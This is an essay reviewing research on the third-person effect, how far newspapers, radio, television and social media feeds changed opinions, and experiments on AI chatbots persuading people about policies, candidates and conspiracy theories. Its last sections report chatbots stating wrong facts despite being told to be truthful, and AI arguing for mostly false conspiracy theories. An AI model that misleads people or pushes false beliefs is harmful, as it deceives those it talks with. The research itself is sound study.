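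Davison traced the idea to a story from the Second World War. Japanese leaflets urged black American soldiers at Iwo Jima to give up or desert, saying Japan had no quarrel with them. Nothing suggests that any soldier was tempted, but a reshuffle of the officers followed and the unit withdrew the next day. If the leaflets were the reason, they worked by changing what commanders thought of their own men. Years later, Davison asked West German journalists how much newspaper editorials influenced readers. They commonly answered that editorials had little effect on "people like you and me" but quite a lot on the ordinary reader.

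### How big the gap is, and who is wrong

By 1999 researchers had published 45 articles testing whether people think the media affect others more than themselves, and all of them found that people do. In 2000 Paul, Salwen and Dupagne combined 32 such analyses and found an average correlation of 0.50 between whether a question was about oneself or others and how much influence people reported. On the usual conversion, that is a gap of about 1.15 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. The gap is large for research on the media, but the estimate is probably too high for the general public, because studies of students and of samples that weren't random found wider gaps. The gap didn't shrink when Price and Tewksbury had different people answer the two questions, which suggests that it doesn't appear only because researchers ask about oneself and others side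 by side.

Vanity seems to be part of the reason. Undergraduates thought that cigarette advertisements influenced others more than themselves, but thought the reverse about warnings against smoking and drunk driving. People are apparently willing to see themselves as influenced when it reflects well on them. They also tend to think that more distant groups are easier to influence. Students thought violent and misogynistic rap lyrics would affect themselves least and young people in New York or Los Angeles most.

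Some of these people must be wrong. Suppose a cross-section of the public rates how easily they and the average person are swayed, using the same scale for both. If everyone judged correctly, the two averages would match, because the people answering are the public. A gap between them doesn't show which rating is mistaken. Davison noticed this himself, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Third Person Effect*. He described two American surveys from 1945 in which nearly four in five people said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude to Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Davison wondered whether we exaggerate the effects on others or underestimate the effects on ourselves.

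Mercier would say that people are right to think they are hard to sway, but wrong to think their neighbours are easier to sway. Ellul would say the reverse, at least about intellectuals. Populists have to side with Mercier, which means accepting that ordinary people are rather bad at knowing how other people think.

### Who fears misinformation

Altay and Acerbi tested whether this low opinion of others explains why people fear misinformation. In February 2022 they surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom and 302 in the United States, recruited through a website that pays people to answer questions. They pre-registered the surveys, filing their predictions and methods beforehand. They measured fear by asking how big a problem made-up news is in the country, whether false news is a problem for democracy, and how much "fake news" threatens society.

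They then measured five things that might predict the fear. To measure the third-person effect, they asked people to rate their own ability to spot false news on a seven-point scale, along with that of their friends and family and of people in general. British participants gave themselves 5.14 on average, their friends and family 4.18, and people in general 3.47. The American averages were 5.13, 4.17 and 3.27. Each person's score was their rating of themselves minus the average of their other two ratings. That works out to an average of about 1.3 points for the British participants and 1.4 for the Americans.

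The table gives each factor's correlation with fear, then its regression coefficient, which estimates how much fear changes with that factor when the other four stay the same.

| Factor | UK correlation | UK regression | US correlation | US regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of new technology | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Belief that society's problems have clear causes and simple solutions | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
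| Belief that the world is dangerous | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Belief that false news is hard for everyone to spot | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Third-person effect | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The third-person effect had the strongest correlation with worry in both countries, well ahead of dislike of technology, which hardly mattered in the United States. In the American regression, though, belief in simple solutions was a slightly stronger predictor. All five factors together explained only about 10% of the differences in how much people worried.

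Altay and Acerbi also examined the parts of the third-person effect separately. People with less confidence in the public's ability to spot false news worried more about it (a correlation of 0.26 in the UK and 0.30 in the US). Confidence in friends and family had little relation to worry (0.10 and 0.07, both small enough to be due to chance). This fits Raymond Williams's point that we see only strangers as masses.

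The surveys can't show that a low opinion of strangers causes fear of misinformation. Someone who reads alarming stories about misinformation every week may come to think that strangers are gullible. In a second pair of surveys, with 300 British and 299 American participants, Altay and Acerbi showed people real headlines from such stories, formatted as Facebook posts. Those who worried more were more willing to like and share them, so worried people may help spread the fear. But this was only what people said they would do, and other research has found that very few people share such headlines when they get the chance.

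Of the participants, 77% thought they were less vulnerable to misinformation than people in general, and 18% thought they were more vulnerable. Many of the 77% may have been right, because three-quarters of a group can be better than its average if the remaining quarter is bad enough, and at least half of these participants had a bachelor's degree. Altay and Acerbi accept that some were, but they think the pessimism about everyone else goes too far, because people identify false news well in surveys, recognise false stories as false more often than true ones as true, and mostly avoid untrustworthy sources.

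### The 2016 figures

Altay and Acerbi also cite a survey that writers on the subject often use to show that people are fooling themselves. For *Many Americans Believe Fake News Is Sowing Confusion* (Barthel, Mitchell and Holcomb, 2016), the Pew Research Center had 1,002 American adults interviewed by telephone a month after Donald Trump's first election. Of these, 88% said that made-up news stories caused Americans a great deal of confusion (64%) or some confusion (24%) about basic facts, and 84% were very confident (39%) or somewhat confident (45%) that they could recognise such stories themselves.

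All of those answers could be true, even though the figures suggest that many people overrate themselves. If the 84% could spot made-up news, the other 16% would still be about 40 million adults, enough for a great deal of confusion. "Somewhat confident" is also a modest claim, and it doesn't compare the speaker with anyone. And a person can recognise a fake story and still lose track of the facts. Barthel and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the confidence is justified, since people may miss fakes or take true stories for false ones.

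Some of the confidence was misplaced, since 16% of people had shared a political story that they later found out was made up. People who said they often saw made-up political news online were more likely than others to say it caused a great deal of confusion (82% against 56%) and to be very confident of spotting it (51% against about a third). So worry about made-up news and confidence in spotting it may go together partly because some people see more of it, or think they do. Richer people were also more likely to say it caused a great deal of confusion (73% of those earning at least $75,000 a year, against 58% of those earning under $30,000), but they were not consistently more confident in their own judgement.

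### The panic that mostly didn't happen

On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio play of *The War of the Worlds* on CBS, much of it written as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate on a generous reading that fewer than 50 people, in a nation of about 130 million, fled outside because of the broadcast. But the next day's *New York Times* had the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and the story became a standard example of what mass media can do to a gullible public.

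Few people heard the broadcast. The ratings company C.E. Hooper found that only 2% of the people it surveyed had tuned in, according to Snopes. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril put the audience higher, at about six million. According to Origins' *Orson Welles’s “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast*, he estimated that 1.7 million of them took the play for real news and about 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed. Even on his figures, more than two-thirds of listeners knew it was a play, and people who were disturbed did not necessarily panic. In the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011), the communication scholar W. Joseph Campbell points out that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries. The historian A. Brad Schwartz, who read listeners' letters about the broadcast, told Michigan Public (2015) that only a small percentage came from people who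 had been genuinely scared.

Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic, because radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression. Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013) argues that they used the broadcast to persuade advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. Schwartz gives a more innocent explanation in Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*. Worried listeners rang the police, newspapers and radio stations, and the calls convinced many journalists that the whole country was hysterical. Both explanations are plausible. If the second is right, the journalists mistook a sensible response for gullibility, since someone who rings a newspaper to ask whether Martians have landed is checking the story.

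Social scientists then made the story respectable. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes how a Princeton radio research project, short of publications and worried about its funding, won a $3,000 grant for what its staff called the "Mass Hysteria Study". Herta Herzog's in-depth interviews with frightened listeners could help explain why people were frightened, but not show how many were. Cantril's book, *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), was more careful than its reputation suggests. Its best-known finding was that listeners with more "critical ability" tended to check the broadcast against other evidence. Later textbooks nonetheless cited the book as proof that early researchers believed in all-powerful media.

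For decades, educated people believed, on weak evidence, that the masses were easily fooled. When Socolow explained this on WNYC Studios, his interviewer, Bob Garfield, remarked that the gullible ones were "us", not the listeners of 1938. Altay and Acerbi think the story lasted because people readily blame new technologies for harm and see others as gullible. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

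### Deepfakes and support for rules

People now have the same fear about AI. A Pew survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that a majority of Americans were highly concerned in September 2024 that AI would be used to create fake information about the presidential candidates. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta found the familiar gap in a pre-registered survey of 1,361 people in Switzerland, who thought that deepfakes affect others more than themselves, by 0.77 standard deviations.

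Davison's second claim, that people act on this perceived gap, has much weaker support. In the Swiss study *Support for deepfake regulation*, people who saw a larger effect on others were only slightly more likely to favour regulation, with a coefficient of 0.07, where 0 would mean no link. Seeing deepfakes as risky and trusting institutions were also associated with support. This fits earlier research. A belief that others are easily influenced predicts willingness to censor pornography and television violence, but several studies found that it didn't predict willingness to censor news or political material. Altay and Acerbi cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Feng and Guo that found the link with support for censorship small at best. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry and the third-person effect* (2026), a study of AI-generated health misinformation, still treats support for content regulation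 as one of the behaviours that the effect drives, but any such influence is weak.

People also want rules for other reasons. In a 2025 survey by Boston University and the polling company Ipsos, 84% of Americans agreed that individuals should be protected from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. Such rules protect the person being imitated rather than the viewers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others, and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended mostly on whether people thought existing EU rules went far enough, and much less directly on their politics. So it would be unfair to treat everyone who wants to restrict AI fakes as an elitist about public opinion.

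The fear can also do harm if the fakes persuade no one, as may have happened with the leaflets at Iwo Jima. Altay and Acerbi cite an experiment in which hearing politicians and journalists talk about fake news lowered people's trust in the media and made them less likely to believe true stories. Other researchers found that alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos.

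### Could the fear still be right?

Explaining why people hold a fear can weaken that fear as evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. If people would worry about misinformation whether or not it was dangerous, then the number who worry is weak evidence of the danger. Some support for this comes from research that Altay and Acerbi cite, which found no relation between how much a country's people fear misinformation and how common it is there. To find out how dangerous misinformation is, we have to measure how propaganda, advertising and chatbots affect people's opinions.

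Some groups may also be much easier to mislead than others, and a gap between averages can't rule this out. Listeners who tuned in late to Welles's play missed the opening announcement and had to wait almost 40 minutes for a disclaimer, during which an actor imitated President Roosevelt's voice. Tuning in late made them more likely to be fooled, however clever they were. De Nadal and Jančárik make a similar argument about Slovakia, where trust is low, and Altay and Acerbi agree that alarm is justified in countries where misinformation is common.

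Asking people who is vulnerable is a poor way to identify vulnerable groups. *Third-Person Effects on the Perceptions of Deepfake Harms Among Seniors* (2025) surveyed 153 people aged 55 and over, an age group that many would name first as vulnerable. Respondents thought others were much more likely than they were to encounter every kind of deepfake harm in the survey (physical, financial, emotional, societal and relational). They may be right, but a 2021 study by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, which the *International AI Safety Report* also cites, concluded that people can't detect deepfakes but think they can. Deepfakes have improved a great deal since then.

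Elitists can also use this psychology against populists. If people deny being influenced because admitting it is unflattering, then populists might believe the public is hard to fool because they belong to the public and the belief flatters them.

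## How far did earlier media and targeted advertising change minds?

Step 2 of the elitist argument is that whoever controls information technology controls what people think. Researchers have been testing versions of this claim for more than eighty years, for newspapers, radio, leaflets, television and social media feeds. Most of the measured effects are small. The larger ones tend to occur when people hear one side for a long time or already lean towards what they hear.

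### Needles and neighbours

Few scholars seem to have believed anything as crude as the "hypodermic needle" model that textbooks often begin with, in which audiences simply absorb the media's message. Even Lippmann thought propaganda had limits.

Textbooks credit a study of the 1940 American presidential election with refuting the model. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed the same 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, about once a month from May to November. Only about 8% of them switched from one party to the other. For most, the campaign strengthened a choice they had already made. The interviewees mentioned conversations as an influence more often than radio or print. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested a "two-step flow", in which ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow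 the news closely, and from them to people who pay less attention.

In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld looked for these opinion leaders among about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. The leaders were mostly ordinary friends and relatives, and the women others consulted about films were usually not the ones they consulted about politics. On public affairs, though, the leaders tended to have higher social status than the people they influenced.

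The two-step flow supports the first step of the elitist argument but weakens the second, because people seem to copy those they know and can question. Still, opinion leaders got much of their material from the same newspapers and radio stations as everyone else, so if all those outlets carried the same lie, opinion leaders might only delay its spread.

### Points, deviations and persuasion rates

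Researchers usually report effects in percentage points or in standard deviations. An effect of one percentage point means that one more person in every hundred votes or answers a certain way. Standard deviations are more useful for answers on a scale. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 points. On a scale, the same effect would move someone from the middle of the population past about 4 people in every 100.

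An effect can also look large or small depending on whom you count. In an invented example, a new television channel raises a party's vote share in a town by 0.5 percentage points, and 5% of the town watches it. If half the viewers would have voted for the party anyway, the channel can win over only 2.5% of the town. It wins over 0.5%, which is 20% of the people it could have persuaded. Elitists will probably quote this 20%, which economists call the persuasion rate, while populists will probably quote the 0.5 points.

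### Why would anyone listen?

In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, a set of excerpts from his 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier gives an evolutionary reason for expecting effects to be small. He credits the basic idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague.

1. Both sides have to gain from communication on average. If listeners didn't, they would evolve to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves can lose their sight.
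2. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners.
3. So listeners gain on average only if they can reject most of the harmful messages.
4. Humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, so they must be good at checking what they hear.

Mercier thinks our ancestors started out suspicious and became more open to information from others. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust each other. Humans can be more open because they check what they are told. The idea comes from *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper Mercier wrote with Sperber, Clément and others. He now calls it open vigilance, to stress that the main purpose of checking is to let us learn from others. In experiments, most people get a trick puzzle wrong and feel sure they are right, but they change their minds quite easily when someone shows them the correct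 reasoning.

The third step allows for more deception than it seems to. If a true message benefits a listener by 10 units and a false one harms her by 20, she gains on average from listening as long as fewer than one message in three is false. Evolution would therefore favor listening even when a good deal of lying succeeds. People also evolved in small groups where they knew who was speaking to them, and they see political advertisements in different conditions.

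Mercier once gave twenty euros to a man who pretended to be a doctor without a wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* uses this story against him. Mercier explains that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face, and the reviewer replies that every society has such norms and people willing to exploit them. The reviewer also suggests that vigilance leads to better tricks, as when rival shamans put on increasingly elaborate performances to convince sceptical neighbours. Fraud does show that some people can be fooled some of the time. But a swindler can make a living by fooling five people in a thousand, and a propagandist usually needs to persuade far more than that to win an election.

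Long-lived false beliefs are harder for Mercier to explain. He argues that people hold many strange beliefs only "reflectively": they sincerely profess them but rarely act on them. Someone who really discovers that her employer is running a conspiracy keeps quiet out of fear, whereas conspiracy theorists hold public meetings. This explains belief in a flat earth well, but it does not fit the belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election, over which a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

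However, heavy exposure to propaganda doesn't seem to explain why that belief lasted. The political scientist Jason Reifler and his co-authors combined surveys with records of what people read online, and found that most Trump supporters came across little about fraud of any kind around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Trump supporters were less likely than Biden supporters to see articles that challenged the fraud claims, mainly because they chose different news outlets. Their vigilance may have worked as it should, but the information they saw contained few corrections.

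### Campaigns and Cambridge Analytica

The best evidence of weak effects comes from experiments that campaigns ran during real elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. The table gives the average effects from the earlier studies, with the range of values that the data reasonably allow.

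| What the campaign did | Effect on the vote, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Vote on a ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

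The first row means that a campaign changes the vote of about one person in 800. Kalla and Broockman treat this as zero, and the average effect in their own experiments was also zero. Rival campaigns can't have cancelled out the effect, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had picked at random. There is less evidence on television and online advertisements than on leaflets, phone calls and canvassing.

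Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have already heard what they care to remember and rely on party labels for the rest. Ballot measures have no party labels, and the same kind of leaflet works there. So voters may resist campaigns largely because they are following a party, which is the kind of copying elitists complain about.

Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), describes one exception, a group that ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters would respond. In one state, this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, and the group found responsive voters only in some elections.

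Cambridge Analytica, the main brand of the British firm SCL, said it could use data to find persuadable voters. It became notorious in 2018 for its use of Facebook data. About 300,000 people had used a personality quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan estimated people's personalities from the pages they had liked, and SCL matched the results to about 30 million American voters to choose which advertisements to show to which groups.

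After a three-year investigation, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reported in its final letter to Parliament that SCL had mostly used standard, freely available software. SCL's models had some success describing the people they were built on but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff doubted them. The company was advertising itself, as Bernays had, and apparently exaggerated when it claimed to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. The regulator also found that SCL had played no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, apart from some early work on the UK Independence Party's data.

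Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the press had misreported this letter, which was limited in scope, as showing that nobody had done anything wrong. The complaint is fair, since the ICO had fined Facebook £500,000 over the affair and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, received a seven-year ban from running companies. The regulator also didn't measure whether the advertisements changed any votes, and it couldn't establish which of Kogan's data the campaigns had used. The letter is good evidence that Cambridge Analytica had no secret technology, but the case that its advertisements did little rests on other research, which Simon says has largely debunked claims of "microtargeting wizardry".

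### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center, attitudes also stayed the same when other researchers showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts.

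In a study of about 63,000 people, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election (*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). This had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the campaigns apparently didn't expect to convert many people on Facebook.

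In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Users saw about 70% less from these sources, but again their beliefs and attitudes didn't measurably change. This was also true of the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for them are less precise. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains that there was little to remove. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day. But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

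The dispute over these experiments is about changes Meta made to its algorithm while they were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 emergency changes around the election, made to slow the spread of false claims about fraud. They estimate that these changes cut the share of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had compared the date-ordered feed with this temporarily cleaner one, and their paper didn't mention the changes.

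This criticism damages some conclusions more than others. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the date-ordered one, and much of that gap may have been temporary. Their finding on attitudes holds up better, because if the emergency changes made the two feeds differ more than usual, participants had more reason to change their attitudes. The criticism does more damage to the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, which removed misinformation from feeds that Meta had already partly cleaned and so was a weaker test than it would have been in a normal month. Rizoiu adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it twice, that the participants were volunteers, and that 12 of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees.

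### Turning an algorithm on

All of these experiments took something away, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using an algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. They worked without X's help, so the company had no say in the design.

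Among people who had been using the date-ordered feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right by about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations on several questions. For example, 25.2% of them said the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. But people who switched from the algorithm to the date-ordered feed didn't change their views, which matches the Facebook results. This is probably because the algorithm had introduced them to conservative activists, whom they chose to follow and kept following after switching it off. If so, the Facebook experiments may have switched the algorithm off too late to detect its effect.

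This is probably the best recent evidence that whoever runs a platform can change people's opinions, but only about 1,200 people were in the group that could switch the algorithm on, and the gap over the Trump investigations could be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Those people had all chosen to avoid X's default feed, so they may not be typical. The effect on views of the investigations seems to have been concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters, and party loyalty didn't measurably change. In two-step terms, the platform introduced people to new opinion leaders, and the users decided which ones to keep following.

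### Fox News and Nazi radio

Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the new conservative channel Fox News in about 20% of American towns. Which towns got it had little to do with local politics once researchers allowed for the towns' other characteristics, so differences in how their voting changed could plausibly be traced to the channel. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel. They estimated that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers, depending on how the audience is counted.

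George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If Fox News reached even a fifth of the state's voters, a shift of 0.4 points among them would be almost 5,000 votes. A half-point shift can therefore change who governs a country, even though more than 99 in 100 voters don't change their vote.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and four colleagues, compares areas of Germany with better and worse radio reception. Until 1933 the radio carried news that favoured the democratic government, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts, and within weeks, in the last competitive election, radio was helping them. The technology and the listeners were the same, but different people were in charge. Of the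 studies discussed here, this one gives step 2 the most support.

Even then, radio didn't control what everyone thought. Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts encouraged attacks on Jews and denunciations to the authorities, especially in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. They had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low. Mercier adds that by the Second World War the regime could no longer get Germans to believe its propaganda, so it tried to discredit the BBC instead. But a government may be able to do terrible harm just by encouraging people who already hate their neighbours.

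### True stories that mislead

True stories can matter more than the false ones fact-checkers look for. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines from the first three months of 2021. They reasoned that a story's impact is its effect on each viewer multiplied by the number of viewers. This resembles Zaller's model of receiving and accepting a message. They tested 130 headlines on thousands of people and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

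Seeing false claims about the COVID-19 vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But few people saw them on Facebook, where links flagged by fact-checkers made up only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Flagged links lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories suggesting that vaccines were harmful lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw one of these unflagged stories, a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination.

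The estimate of 2.28 points assumes that headlines have the same effect on Facebook as in a survey, and that people do what they say they intend to do. Mercier would also object that stories are not the main cause of vaccine refusal. Since the first inoculations in Britain, he says, a small share of people everywhere have opposed them, because putting something from a disease into a healthy child feels wrong. The reasons people give vary by place and period, and have included autism, sterility and turning into a cow. He is probably right about the committed opponents, but a story could sway people who are only hesitant.

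The *Tribune*'s readers hardly seem gullible. They read an accurate report in a respected newspaper and drew a reasonable but mistaken conclusion. One death is almost no evidence about a vaccine's risk. Open vigilance gives little protection here, since the source was trustworthy and the facts were true.

### What short experiments miss

The media may affect what people think about more than what they think. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw called this agenda-setting in 1972, after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 election almost exactly in order of how much the news had emphasised them. Their study couldn't rule out that editors were covering the issues their readers already cared about. The X experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned people to feeds at random, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more priority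 to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation. An experiment that measures only how people intend to vote would miss this effect.

Experiments on individuals are also poorly suited to measuring effects that spread from person to person. If opinion leaders pass on what they read, some of the message reaches the control group, and the measured effect shrinks. Other effects exist only in how people interact. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that chronological feeds consistently make political debate on a platform less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues found no change in how individual users felt about the other party.

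The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalty may take longer to change than an experiment lasts. Philine Widmer, who worked on the X experiment, told PsyPost that its effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. Multiplying the seven-week effect up to ten years would be a mistake, though, because influence can fade, as it did when campaigns contacted voters early, and people who already follow every activist they like may have little further to move. Fox News had been on air for at most four years when DellaVigna and Kaplan measured its effect, and it had moved the vote by less than a point.

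## How far can AI change minds?

Unlike newspapers, radio stations and social media feeds, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become better than any human at persuasion long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. Three years later Elon Musk wrote that extremely persuasive superintelligent systems would "one-shot" many people, or overwhelm them at the first encounter, and that he might be one of them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes both predictions and replies that AI can win a debate but can't make anyone listen to it.

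Experiments on people who have agreed to listen give Altman a good deal of support. Simon describes one in which researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 British people discuss politics with 19 language models. Participants' opinions moved by about 10 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Telling the models to use many facts made them more persuasive, but letting them tailor arguments to each person's attitudes and background added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored AI messages did not clearly beat a generic one, though they found no clear gain from conversation either. Personal profiles like those Cambridge Analytica advertised would therefore probably add little even now.

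### Against champion debaters

Those experiments didn't show whether a skilled person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the stranger was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

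Some of the human persuaders had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

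| Who did the persuading | Effect compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them question the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did about 4 points worse than the AI.

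The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. But 13 groups is a small sample, and slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

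Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. The three-to-one ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away pennies you received a few minutes ago is also much easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

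Opinion changes lasted a little better. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero.

Altman was therefore right about text conversations between strangers, where AI already beats world champions. But what Musk fears would require much more than that. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a very large effect for a 14-minute conversation, but more than half still didn't support the policy, and most of the average shift disappeared within a year.

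### Candidates and conspiracy theories

People might be easier to move on a policy they have barely thought about than on a presidential candidate. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested the effect of chatbots on views of candidates during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature*. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots strengthened supporters' views but had more effect on opponents, and facts worked better than talk about personality. Simon adds that the conversations had more effect than traditional video advertisements.

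About a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They could have been on their guard, which makes the result more impressive, but they had also agreed to hear the case, which many voters never do. The chatbots got some facts wrong, although the researchers had told them to be truthful.

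An AI that persuades with facts might do much worse when it has no true facts to use. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

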